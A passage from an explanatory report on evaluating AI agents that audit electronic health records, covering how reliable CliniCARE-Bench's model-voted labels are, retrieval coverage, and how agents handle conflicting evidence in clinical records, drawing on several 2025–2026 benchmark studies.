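If the 24 split cases are typical, about a quarter of the 183 split labels, or roughly 46, may be wrong. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 22 to 82 wrong labels. The unanimous labels look much better, but 46 agreements out of 46 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or as many as 35 wrong labels among the 556.

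Errors on this scale could easily change the top of the ranking. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 5 by 76.1% to 75.6%, a difference of four cases. Its lead over the lowest-scoring system, Qwen 3.7 Plus at 65.3%, was 81 cases, which such errors are much less likely to reverse. Several of these developers have since released newer models.

Some of the 46 labels may be disputed rather than wrong. Two clinicians separately reviewed another 25 cases, one from each scenario, and gave the same verdict in only 80% of them, so no label could match both clinicians' verdicts in the other 20%.

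Chatrath and colleagues point out that the reference verdicts agreed with each clinician more closely (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.69). This pattern can arise whether or not the models' majority verdict is right. If two clinicians each accept that verdict nine times in ten and depart from it independently, they will agree with each other only about eight times in ten. This may partly explain the kappas, since both clinicians had read the same three reports.

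### The clinicians read reports, not records

The clinicians did not search the patient records themselves. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the review was therefore not truly independent, and say they wanted to save the clinicians' time for medical judgement. However, their announcement describes the result as agreement with "independent clinician judgment".

If all three models had overlooked patient A's second creatinine reading, a clinician working from their reports would probably have approved a wrong label. In the 75-case sample, 38% of the errors the clinicians flagged in the reports were misapplied criteria, and 24% were missed evidence. But the clinicians could recognize missed evidence mainly when another report contained it, so its true share may be higher.

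People also tend to accept suggestions they are shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers labelled texts with and without suggestions from GPT-4. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels chosen by groups of three annotators overlapped with GPT-4's, and the overlap rose sharply when annotators saw the suggestions first. The task was subjective, and clinicians who must give a medical rationale may be harder to influence. Still, any such influence should be strongest when three reports all give the same verdict, which makes the 46 out of 46 result hard to interpret.

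A better check would hide the models' answers from the physicians. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, did this for MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations whose original labels came partly from GPT-4. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times, and kept a new label if at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then worked out their own answers for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the original labels in 20% of these cases and the new ones in 74%.

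The newer model's labels were much better, but about a quarter were still wrong in the cases most likely to cause trouble. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or could not be calculated from the notes. Grading recent models against the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

Blind review took relatively little work there because each case came with a short patient narrative. For CliniCARE-Bench, a clinician would have to search a full record, which is probably why the team avoided blind review. It wouldn't need to cover every case, though. Blindly reviewing fifty unanimous cases would test the unanimous labels much better than the 46 cases that clinicians checked from reports.

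### Two of the voters also took the test

Two of the three models that voted on the reference verdicts, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the sixteen systems graded against them. The third, Claude Opus 4.8, was not in the main evaluation, but its successor Opus 5 was. If GPT-5.5 misreads a kind of record in the same way when voting and when being tested, and one other voter makes the same mistake, the wrong verdict becomes the reference and GPT-5.5 gets credit for matching it.

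The results don't show whether this happened often. GPT-5.5 came first, 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company. Either an advantage from voting or real differences between the models could explain that lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro came only seventh.

Chatrath and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5's vote was redundant in the 556 unanimous cases, since the other two models agreed without it. That is true, but it doesn't help if all three made the same mistake. How likely this is depends on how far the models' errors are correlated. For two models that judge whether claims are true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept a false claim as

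p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%. With four possible verdicts, two models can also be wrong in different ways, so the chance that they agree on the same wrong verdict is somewhat lower.

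The CliniCARE-Bench team chose voters from three companies, but this may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with published weights, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With a second way of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The study used simple claims and mostly different models from the CliniCARE-Bench voters, so its percentages don't carry over to clinical audits.

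Using stronger models may not fix this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The six CliniCARE-Bench labels that clinicians rejected fit this pattern, since each time one model gave the clinician's answer but was outvoted.

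The simplest remedy is to use voters that aren't among the systems being tested. Otherwise, the team could rescore the systems without GPT-5.5's vote. The reference verdicts would stay the same in cases where the vote was unanimous or the other two voters had outvoted GPT-5.5. Where GPT-5.5 was part of a two-to-one majority, the remaining voters would disagree, and those cases could be sent to clinicians or left out of the comparison. If GPT-5.5 still came first, its lead would be more convincing.

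### Labels from physicians and from database queries

Physicians can instead review every case, as they did for the 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026). The tasks are based on real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Agents have to search a patient's record and then act on it, for example by ordering a test. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks for clear instructions, sound medicine, fair scoring and consistency with the record. A language model revised the tasks in response to their comments, and physicians approved or rejected each edit. They repeated this process until they had approved everything.

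This means that physicians reviewed every task, whereas clinicians checked only a sample of the CliniCARE-Bench verdicts. The reviewers could still have been anchored, because they assessed a proposed solution instead of working out their own. The main drawback is the small number of tasks. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points for a score of 76% on 750 cases. A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between a few very reliable labels and many slightly less reliable ones.

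A tester can set labels with database queries instead of voting or case-by-case review. The tester writes the question as code, runs it on the records and uses the result as the label. Anyone can rerun the code and get the same answer. This works well for facts in structured data, such as a patient's highest creatinine in a given window, but badly when the answer depends on free text, such as whether a doctor meant to stop a drug.

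Even for structured data, the code can answer a slightly different question from the one in the test. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had experts audit two popular tests of database querying, neither specifically medical. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those they examined in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question was about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the query used a column that included kindergarten. Some of the errors were ambiguous questions rather than faulty code.

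These errors affected the rankings. Jin, Zhu and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 agents, some of which moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from seventh to first, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. In a clinical benchmark, a faulty query could mislabel every patient it applied to, but the mistake would be consistent, so a tester could correct it once and rerun the code.

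Developers can also generate labels on a much larger scale. For *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract medical relationships from coded patient records, such as insulin as a treatment for high blood sugar, and checked them against medical knowledge bases. This produced 960,067 questions without a physician reviewing each one. A knowledge base can confirm that insulin treats high blood sugar but not why a particular patient received it, so the method suits tests of general clinical inference better than audits of what happened to one person.

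Combining these methods makes sense for many audit questions. In the kidney scenario, a query could list every creatinine reading in the window and apply the two thresholds for all 30 patients. Physicians could then focus on the patients for whom arithmetic isn't enough, such as those with an unstable baseline or an unexplained dialysis order.

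## Testing whether the agent finds the relevant parts of the record

The kidney rules are mostly arithmetic once someone has listed every creatinine reading from the 48 hours after a scan. An agent has to make that list itself, and how much it has to search depends on how the tester presents the record.

### Four ways to present a record

The simplest test gives the model a prepared extract of the record. For patient A in the kidney example, the extract would contain the baseline of 0.9, the time of the scan and the two later readings, 1.1 and 1.3. A model that is given all this and still answers "no" has misapplied the rules. But the test can't show whether the model would have found the second reading in the full record, and the extract is a hint because someone has already decided what matters.

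The tester can instead paste the full history into the prompt. The model then has to pick out the relevant entries, but it doesn't have to decide where to look. The tester also can't see which entries it used. Very long records may not fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the record into passages, indexes them, and gives the model the ones that best match the question. This costs little to run, and the tester can see which passages the model received. But a search for "kidney injury after CT" may not match a line that reads "creatinine 1.3", and in the simplest version the model can't search again. The test may therefore measure how well the index works instead of how well the model finds relevant information.

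Live tools let the model choose each search, read the result and decide whether to continue. This is the only one of the four designs that fully tests how the model plans its search and decides when to stop, and it leaves a trace of the steps the model took. But the score also depends on the tools. If a tool returns only the latest twenty laboratory values, every model that relies on it will miss any older ones.

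Chatrath and colleagues designed the single-patient tools in CliniCARE-Bench to return entries without joining or summarizing them, so the agent itself has to match a scan order to its report. Where no tool fits, the agent can query the database in SQL, a standard query language, through a capped, read-only fallback. The harness logs these queries separately, which shows how often an agent bypassed the clinical tools. The agent uses a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to calculate severity scores, intervals and other values missing from the record, and the harness keeps the commands and their output.

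If the agent could search the record only through SQL, the test would partly measure how well a model writes queries for MIMIC-IV's 41 tables. EHR-Complex, another 2026 benchmark built on MIMIC-IV, tests this skill. According to Chatrath and colleagues, its cases cover single patients and whole populations and require SQL or Python. A hospital may want an agent that can both write queries and choose what to search for, but failures in these two skills need different fixes.

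Tests with live tools are recent. *MedAgentBench* (2025) was, as far as its developers knew, the first benchmark to require agents to interact autonomously with a medical records environment. It had 300 tasks written by clinicians and 100 patient profiles with more than 700,000 records. The twelve models in its original evaluation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date. Liu and colleagues describe most of its tasks as single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. An agent can look in the wrong place during these tasks, but it rarely has to judge whether it has searched enough.

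### Retrieval coverage

Chatrath and colleagues measure an agent's search by its retrieval coverage, the share of a case's required sources that it queried correctly. The required sources are the MIMIC-IV tables listed for the scenario. A query is correct only if it specifies the right patient and, where relevant, the right admission or stay and the right dates. If a case requires five tables, and the agent queries four correctly but queries the fifth for the wrong admission, its coverage is 0.8.

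A correctly scoped query counts even if it returns nothing, because an empty result can be the evidence. In the kidney scenario, the agent may use the creatinine at admission as the baseline only after it has searched the period 3 to 12 months earlier and found nothing. An agent that skipped the search might use the same baseline and reach the same verdict, but it would have no grounds for that choice. Scope is especially important here because a search under the wrong patient number can also return nothing.

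In the August 2026 evaluation, average coverage ranged from 0.689 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.900 for Kimi K2.7 Code, with the other fourteen systems between 0.813 and 0.878. Coverage was almost uncorrelated with accuracy across the sixteen systems (rank correlation about −0.06). Kimi ranked thirteenth in accuracy with 66.5%, while Gemini ranked seventh with 72.7%.

This may be partly because the measure is coarse. It works at the level of tables, so an agent that looked up a patient's potassium in the right window gets credit for the laboratory table even if it never looked at creatinine. An agent can also lose credit for a sound approach, such as confirming a scan from the discharge summary. The averages leave out runs in which the agent retrieved no patient records, which are presumably the worst searches. On the other hand, software computes coverage from the trace by fixed rules, so anyone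 can reproduce the score exactly and see which tables the agent missed. A separate measure, finding coverage, checks whether the final report covers the required findings.

### Did the agent miss the evidence or misuse it?

An agent that is wrong about patient A may never have retrieved the reading of 1.3, or it may have retrieved the reading and compared it with the wrong baseline. Better search tools would help only in the first case. The tester can tell which happened by checking whether the reading appears in the tool results.

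The tester can also run the same case with the live record and with a prepared extract. If the model is right with the extract but wrong with the record, it had trouble finding the evidence or noticing it among everything else. If it is wrong with both, better search alone probably won't help. Each version needs several runs.

In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Chinese-language records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. They took decision rules from textbooks and guidelines, used software and language models to find the points in the records where a rule applied, and produced 1,500 multiple-choice questions about those decisions. For each question, they removed everything recorded after the decision.

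Every model answered each question from three different inputs: the supporting evidence alone, all entries from the day of the decision, or the full history up to that point. The full history averaged about 30,800 tokens, with 479 laboratory tests and 25 clinical notes. The table shows eight of the 17 models.

| Model | Evidence alone | Same-day entries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
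| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.2% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| HealthGPT-Pro-8B | 73.5% | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Average of all 17 | 73.0% | 56.4% | 58.5% |

All 17 models scored lower with the full history than with the extracted evidence alone, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. The full history contained the same evidence, so the models often failed to notice it or gave it too little weight. Some of the gap may arise because the extract contains a hint about what the question depends on. Even with that hint, the best model got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Incorrect reference answers explain few of these errors, since three clinicians audited a sample of 100 reference answers and found 96 correct,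 one incorrect and three uncertain.

Adding earlier visits to the same-day entries raised models' scores by only about two points on average. Three of the five medical models did worse with the full history. Xiang and colleagues link this to context windows shorter than 256,000 tokens, but Gemma 4 E4B and Phi-4-mini, two general models with windows about half that size, did better with the full history.

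Accuracy with the full history averaged 61.0% on questions that required one easily visible item, 58.9% on those that combined several items from the same visit or nearby, and 54.2% on those that depended on earlier visits or long-term trends. Accuracy also fell as histories grew longer. Neither pattern separates trouble finding the evidence from trouble using it, because questions that depend on months of evidence may be harder even when the agent is given that evidence. Breaking down the evidence-only scores in the same ways would help to distinguish the two, but Xiang and colleagues report those scores only for all questions together.

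The team then tried six ways of giving three Qwen3.5 models access to the same full histories.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| Full history as page images | 52.7% | 11,433 |
| Search index | 58.9% | 4,308 |
| Search index favoring recent entries | 59.2% | 4,089 |
| Rolling weekly summary | 57.9% | 61,968 |
| Agent with a search tool | 64.2% | 35,786 |

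The agent, which could search for up to 20 turns, beat the full-history prompt by about 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.1). The same three models averaged 75.1% when given only the evidence, so active search recovered roughly 30% of the accuracy they had lost with the full history. The search index did about as well as the full-history prompt with a seventh of the tokens, which makes it a reasonable choice where cost matters most.

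Compressing the history was less successful. For the rolling summary, the models read the entries one week at a time and updated the summary after each week. This used twice as many tokens as the full-history prompt, and accuracy on questions that depended on earlier visits fell by 4.8 points. A likely reason is that a summary written at week 12 of a pregnancy omits details that only turn out to matter for a question at week 36.

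*ClinTraceBench* (2026) covers another kind of converted record, dialogues derived from patient records, and focuses on reasoning that a tester can verify against the source. After any such conversion, the tester should check that the new version still contains the necessary facts. Otherwise a model may lose marks for missing a fact that the conversion removed.

The commercial models in ObGynLongBench were all small, fast versions, and the open models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would perform.

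### An agent against three simpler methods

Pregnancy records cover months, but records of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, can cover many treatments over a decade or more, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) studied 811 patients treated at a Munich hospital between 2001 and 2026. Their records included 44,962 documents and about 1.3 million laboratory values.

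The team wrote 48 question templates and selected five questions for each of 100 patients. Some questions needed only a lookup, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug on a given date. Others required reconstructing a sequence of events, such as the start date and dose of each treatment cycle, or applying a set of criteria, such as those for a stem cell transplant. Two oncologists from a group of four independently read each chart before any system ran, and a senior hematologist resolved their disagreements. This blind review produced 469 reference answers. CliniCARE-Bench has no comparable review.

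The same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then answered the questions in four ways. In single-pass retrieval, it received the results of one search of an index. In iterative retrieval, it turned the question into several searches, and the software reranked the results and searched again if they seemed insufficient. In the full-context method, it received as many documents as fit in its context window, starting with the newest.

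The agent wrote a search plan and kept notes on what was missing. It could filter reports and laboratory values by date and use calculators for standard clinical scores. It also chose from a library of 41 "skills", which are written instructions for tasks such as assessing eligibility or deciding between contradictory entries. The table shows agreement with the reference answers, averaged over ten runs.

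| Method | All questions | Lookup | Sequence of events | Set of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% |
| Iterative retrieval | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% |
| Full context | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% |
| Agent | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% |

The agent's overall lead over each other method was statistically significant, and its lead was largest on questions with sets of criteria. On the longest records, the agent led full context by 75.3% to 61.8%, but this group had only ten patients. These records were longer than about 245,000 tokens, so the full-context method probably had to leave out their oldest documents.

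The agent may have won because of its skills, which are written clinical advice, rather than because it searched better. Moll and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time. Removing the search filters, the plan, the notes or the calculators lowered its score by at most 0.4 points each. Removing the skills lowered it by 3.0 points overall and by 11.8 points on the questions with sets of criteria, to 53.3%, below both iterative retrieval and full context. The other three methods never had the skills, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of the advice. A fairer test would give the same advice to all four methods.

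The agent's lead over the best alternative also depended on the model. It was 5.9 points with GLM-4.5-Air and 5.3 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but only 0.3 with Qwen3-Next-80B. With Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest scores of the five models tested, iterative retrieval narrowly beat the agent, 82.4% to 81.6%. Stronger models may therefore benefit less from the agent. Commercial models would have tested this better, but the hospital's privacy rules didn't allow them.

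Moll and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 myeloma patients from MIMIC-IV. The agent again came first, with 84.9%, but single-pass retrieval moved from last to second and full context from second to last, although they report that the ranking held. With only 89 questions, these differences are uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the answers to the lookup questions were negative, so a system that always said "no" would have done well on that part.

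The study also separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Two reviewers checked the documents cited in 96 of the agent's answers, 48 that matched the reference answer and 48 that didn't. The documents fully supported all 48 matching answers and 26 of the others. Of the remaining 22 answers, 18 had no support at all. For 15 of those 18, the agent had failed to retrieve the relevant document, and for the other three, it had retrieved the document but not used it.

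Failed retrieval therefore explains most of the unsupported answers but fewer than half of the mismatches in this sample. Some mismatches weren't errors. The senior hematologist reviewed all 115 mismatches from one run and judged 39 of the agent's answers defensible and another 11 correct where the reference was wrong.

Excluding six partly correct answers and two technical failures, the agent made 57 clear errors on the 469 questions (12.2%). The oncologists initially disagreed on a similar number of questions, 64, in ways that involved an error or omission by one of them or a different clinical conclusion. However, 33 of the agent's errors could have changed a clinical decision, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements. The comparison is imperfect because the hematologist judged the agent against the final answers and the oncologists against each other.

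### Longer tasks and longer histories

In PhysicianBench, the agent also has to act on what it finds, and a task takes 27 tool calls on average. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models in 2026, and newer models have appeared since. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with published weights, completed 19%. GPT-5.5 had an estimated 28% chance of completing a task three times in a row.

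The tasks have 670 checkpoints, each of which tests one stage of the work. On average across the models, 12.4% of the failed checkpoints concerned data retrieval, while 50.4% concerned clinical reasoning. It is hard to tell from these percentages whether agents find the evidence and then misinterpret it, because Liu and colleagues classified each failure by what the checkpoint was designed to test. An agent that overlooked a laboratory value and therefore reached the wrong conclusion would fail a reasoning checkpoint, even though the error began with its search. The percentages also depend on how many checkpoints of each type the tasks contain.

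One example from Liu and colleagues looks like a search problem. Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it beat Opus 4.6, and the researchers suggest that deeper exploration helped it stay closer to the record. But more calls don't guarantee success, since Kimi K2.6 made slightly more calls per task than GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of the tasks.

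LongMedBench, also from 2026, uses MIMIC-IV patients with repeated admissions. Chatrath and colleagues describe it as a test of fact retrieval, temporal reasoning and clinical decision-making, and say that benchmarks of this kind mainly score whether the answer or task is correct. Such a score can show that accuracy falls when the history is long, but the tester needs the agent's trace to find out which admissions it read.

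Another problem with real records is that nobody knows everything there is to find in them. *ESL-Bench* (2026) avoids this by using synthetic records that cover several years of clinical examinations and health device readings. Its developers decide in advance which event affects which measurement, so they know the correct answer from how they built the record. This makes the benchmark suitable for questions about causes, which are often impossible to answer from a real record. But synthetic records are less realistic, and an agent that searches a tidy record well may still struggle with pasted notes and billing codes.

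### Signs of a navigation failure in a trace

Searching the wrong encounter is often the easiest failure to see. For the patient with two ICU stays, the agent's query may use the first stay's number when the question is about the second. A query that covers the whole admission can still be acceptable if the agent then uses each scan's time to assign it to a stay.

A wrong time window can be harder to spot, because the query may look reasonable. In the kidney scenario, the reviewer has to check whether the 48 hours start from the scan or from the order. The harness can also change the window on its own. In the myeloma study, after repeated empty searches, the harness requested more results, then shortened the query to its keywords, and finally dropped the date limits. A trace should therefore include both the search the agent requested and the search that ran.

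The tools may again be partly responsible when an agent stops at the first match, such as patient A's reading of 1.1. The laboratory tool in the myeloma study returned five results per test by default, far too few to show every reading over ten years. Stopping early is sometimes fine, since one radiology report is enough to confirm that a patient had a scan. The reviewer has to ask whether another entry could have changed the answer.

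The agent may also never open a required source. In the medication scenario, it might compare the hospital drugs with the discharge list, find no differences and answer "no" without looking at the list of drugs the patient took at home. Every search in that trace could be correct, so the reviewer can catch the omission only by checking the trace against the scenario's list of required sources.

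## Testing how the agent handles conflicting evidence

An agent that opens every required source will often find that two of them conflict. The order log may list an MRI that no report mentions, or the billing codes may include kidney disease although every creatinine reading looks normal. The agent then has to decide which entry to believe, or whether the record supports either.

Two entries in a patient's record can differ and both be correct. For example, a note may give creatinine as 1.1 and a table may give 1.3 because the blood was drawn on different mornings. The agent should first check whether the two entries describe the same thing at the same time. If they do, its next step should depend on the kind of conflict.

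| Conflict | Evidence that could settle it | Report as unresolved when |
|---|---|---|
| An order and the procedure itself | A report, result or administration entry | Nothing shows whether the procedure took place |
| A diagnosis code and laboratory values | All the values from the period, and a note that gives the basis for the diagnosis | Values are sparse, or something else about the patient distorts them |
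| A note and a table | The source closer to the event, and the time each entry refers to | Two equally direct sources differ about the same moment |
| An old entry and a new one | Evidence that the fact changed, or that one entry was a mistake | The fact could have changed and nothing shows whether it did |
| The patient's account and the chart | A pharmacy record, a test, or a question to the patient | The agent can't ask and no other entry bears on the point |
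| One patient's data in another's file | Identifiers, age, sex and medical history | Identity remains in doubt, in which case the agent shouldn't use the data |

For each conflict in a test case, the tester needs to know whether the record contains the evidence in the second column. If the evidence is there, an agent that reports the conflict as unresolved hasn't searched far enough. An agent that picks a side when the evidence is missing is guessing.

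### Why simple rules fail

Trusting the newest entry works for a patient's current dose of a drug, but it fails when clinicians copy old text into new notes. The cancer researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues said a patient's latest notes often contain everything they need, but they would still want earlier notes in case the latest one repeats a copied error. The newest entry can also be the least direct. For example, a discharge summary may paraphrase an earlier report by the radiologist who looked at the scan.

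Some facts also stay true for much longer than others. A two-year-old medication list is a poor guide to what a patient takes today, but a severe reaction to penicillin in 2015 still matters. If a hurried admission note from last month reads "no known allergies", trusting the newer entry could be dangerous.

The rule "trust the structured data" is no better. In the imaging scenario, the free-text radiology report is better evidence than the structured order. When a diagnosis code disagrees with a laboratory value, both are structured, so the rule can't resolve the conflict. Several researchers in Sivaraman and colleagues' study turned to notes because the structured fields were too sparse or served other purposes.

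Trusting the notes instead doesn't help either. One of these researchers takes the date of a cancer diagnosis from pathology specimens, never from a provider's note. Another found two conflicting answers in a single pathology report and would use the one in the diagnostics section rather than the one in the clinical history.

A better default is to prefer the source closest to the event, though this rule also has exceptions. For a blood sample, that source is the laboratory's analyzer, but a potassium reading of 6.8 is unreliable if a note records that the red cells burst in the tube. To find out whether an agent relies on a fixed rule, a tester can write pairs of cases in which the rule gives the right answer in only one.

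### Orders against reports and codes against laboratory values

In CliniCARE-Bench's imaging scenario, the answer is "yes" only if the record contains both an order and a radiology report. If the order was cancelled and there is no report, the answer is lack of data. This second rule is cautious, because a cancelled order usually means that no scan was done. However, a doctor might also cancel a duplicate order after the first one went ahead.

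The published rules don't cover one obvious conflict, an active order without a report. The answer can't be "yes", but it isn't clearly "no" either. The rules list only three reasons for a verdict of "lack of data": the order was cancelled or discontinued, the agent can't assign the order to one stay, or the stay has no recorded dates. "Lack of data" is still the sensible verdict for an active order without a report, and a tester should add this case to the rules. The sixteen systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested in August 2026 averaged 80.6% on this scenario.

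In the renal-trajectory scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient's kidney function got worse over several admissions. It uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood and is calculated from creatinine, age and sex. Codes for a later stage of kidney disease count as worsening only if the laboratory values also show it. If the codes indicate disease or progression but creatinine is flat or only mildly raised, the agent should give the medically ambiguous verdict, and a human should read the case.

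A code can change when the kidneys have barely changed. Suppose a woman has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at age 70 and again at 76. Under the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, which is one of those the scenario allows, her eGFR falls from about 61 to 58 solely because she is older. Stage 3 kidney disease begins below 60, so a new code might appear even though her creatinine is the same.

Laboratory values can mislead too. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail patient who is losing muscle can have a steady creatinine while the kidneys get worse. The eGFR formula accounts for age but not for how much muscle a patient has lost. A falling eGFR is therefore good evidence of decline, but a flat one is weaker evidence of stability. Favoring "no" when eGFR is flat, as in this scenario, will miss some patients whose kidneys are getting worse. Cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle, could settle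 many of these cases, but MIMIC-IV usually lacks it.

The systems averaged 89.2% on this scenario, and none scored below 83%. These scores don't show that the systems handle conflicts between codes and laboratory values well, because many of the 30 patients may not have had such a conflict.

### Three medication lists

The same systems averaged only 66.0% on medication reconciliation, where the hospital list covers the 24 hours before discharge. Here is an invented patient who came in through the emergency department.

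| Drug | Home | Last 24 hours | Discharge | Notes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) | Yes, as "Lipitor" | Yes | Yes | No mention | No difference, since Lipitor is a brand name |
| Metformin (diabetes) | Yes | No | No | Stopped because of poor kidney function | Documented change |
| Apixaban (blood thinner) | Yes | No | No | Held for a procedure, restart the next day | Unintended omission |
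| Lisinopril (blood pressure) | Yes | No | No | No mention | Intent unknown |

Metformin, apixaban and lisinopril look the same in the lists. Only the notes show that a doctor stopped metformin on purpose and meant to restart apixaban. An agent that compares the lists without reading the notes can find all three differences but can't classify them.

The verdict for this admission is "yes", because one important unintended discrepancy is enough. The agent should also list lisinopril separately for a clinician to review. If the team had restarted apixaban as planned, lisinopril would be the only open question and the verdict would change to "medically ambiguous". An agent that assumes somebody forgot the lisinopril would answer "yes" in both cases, which is correct only if apixaban was not restarted.

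The scenario's rules blur this distinction. They count the omission of a long-term drug as a "yes" when the record documents no deliberate reason, which is true of both lisinopril and apixaban. But under the query's instructions, the agent must escalate any difference whose intent it can't establish. The two instructions are consistent only if "yes" requires positive evidence of a mistake, such as the plan to restart apixaban, and the published rules don't include that requirement.

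This overlap may explain part of the low average. Scores ranged from 53% to 87%. GPT-5.5, which ranked first overall, scored 60%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 87%, a difference of eight cases out of 30. A tester who sees such a gap should check whether the two systems interpret the rule differently before concluding that one is better at comparing lists.

The lists can also mislead the agent in other ways. The agent has to count the 24 hours back from the time of discharge, and a drug taken once a week may be missing from that window for no clinical reason. In the scenario, the discharge list also comes from two sources, the discharge note and the prescription table, which may not match.

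### Checking notes against tables

Disagreements between notes and tables seem to be common. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators compared 105 notes with 14 tables of structured data on the same patients. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, because it includes physicians' and nurses' notes. Two annotators worked on each note separately and then settled their differences. They consulted medical professionals about complex judgements.

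The annotators checked 8,042 items, such as drugs, test results and examination findings, and found that the tables didn't support 2,195 (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries, 16% in physicians' notes and 17% in nurses' notes. Not all of these items are errors, because an item counts as inconsistent whenever the tables don't support it, and some are true statements that nobody entered in a table. The labels also don't show whether the note or the table was wrong.

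The team built EHR-Inspector, which divides a note into segments, picks out the items, and uses search tools to look for each one in the tables. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that Google has since replaced, EHR-Inspector found and correctly classified 77% of the items in discharge summaries, 80% in physicians' notes and 73% in nurses' notes. Under stricter grading, which accepted only exact agreement with the annotators, it scored 65% to 73%. An earlier system, CheckEHR, scored 28% to 49% with the same model under the more lenient grading.

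These figures combine consistent and inconsistent items, so it is hard to tell how many conflicts EHR-Inspector caught. In physicians' notes, 84% of the items were consistent, so a system that found every item and called them all consistent would score 84%, higher than EHR-Inspector did. A test of conflict handling should report the detection rate for inconsistent items separately, along with the rate of false alarms.

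The study is more informative about why such checks fail. Kwon and colleagues sorted 100 errors from each of four models, and the most common type in every model was a premature conclusion, made before the model had collected enough evidence. EHR-Inspector normally filters out past events and future plans, which the tables for the current stay wouldn't contain. When the team removed this filter, precision fell from 72% to 63% because the system checked many irrelevant items.

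### The patient's account against the chart

A home medication list often depends on what the patient remembers, and patients change what they take between visits, so the chart may be out of date or the patient may be mistaken. Chatbots with long-term memory commonly handle contradictions by replacing the old fact with the user's latest statement. If a patient mentions that they have stopped their blood thinner, overwriting the old entry erases a conflict that the doctor needs to know about.

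In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a "dual-stream" design that stores the patient's statements separately from a read-only copy of the chart. A language model compares each new statement with the chart and labels it as agreeing with the chart, contradicting it, missing from it, or clinically irrelevant. The researchers prompted the model to give less weight to old medication lists but to keep treating old allergy records as authoritative.

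The team took real text-message conversations between 26 patients and their health coaches, gave each patient a computer-generated medical record, and added 243 invented conversations that each contained a discrepancy. GPT-4o flagged a discrepancy in 84.4% of these when given an accurate summary of what the patient said. When the system had to extract the patient's statements from the conversation, the rate fell to 70.8%, and it cited at least one of the expected chart entries in only 62.6%.

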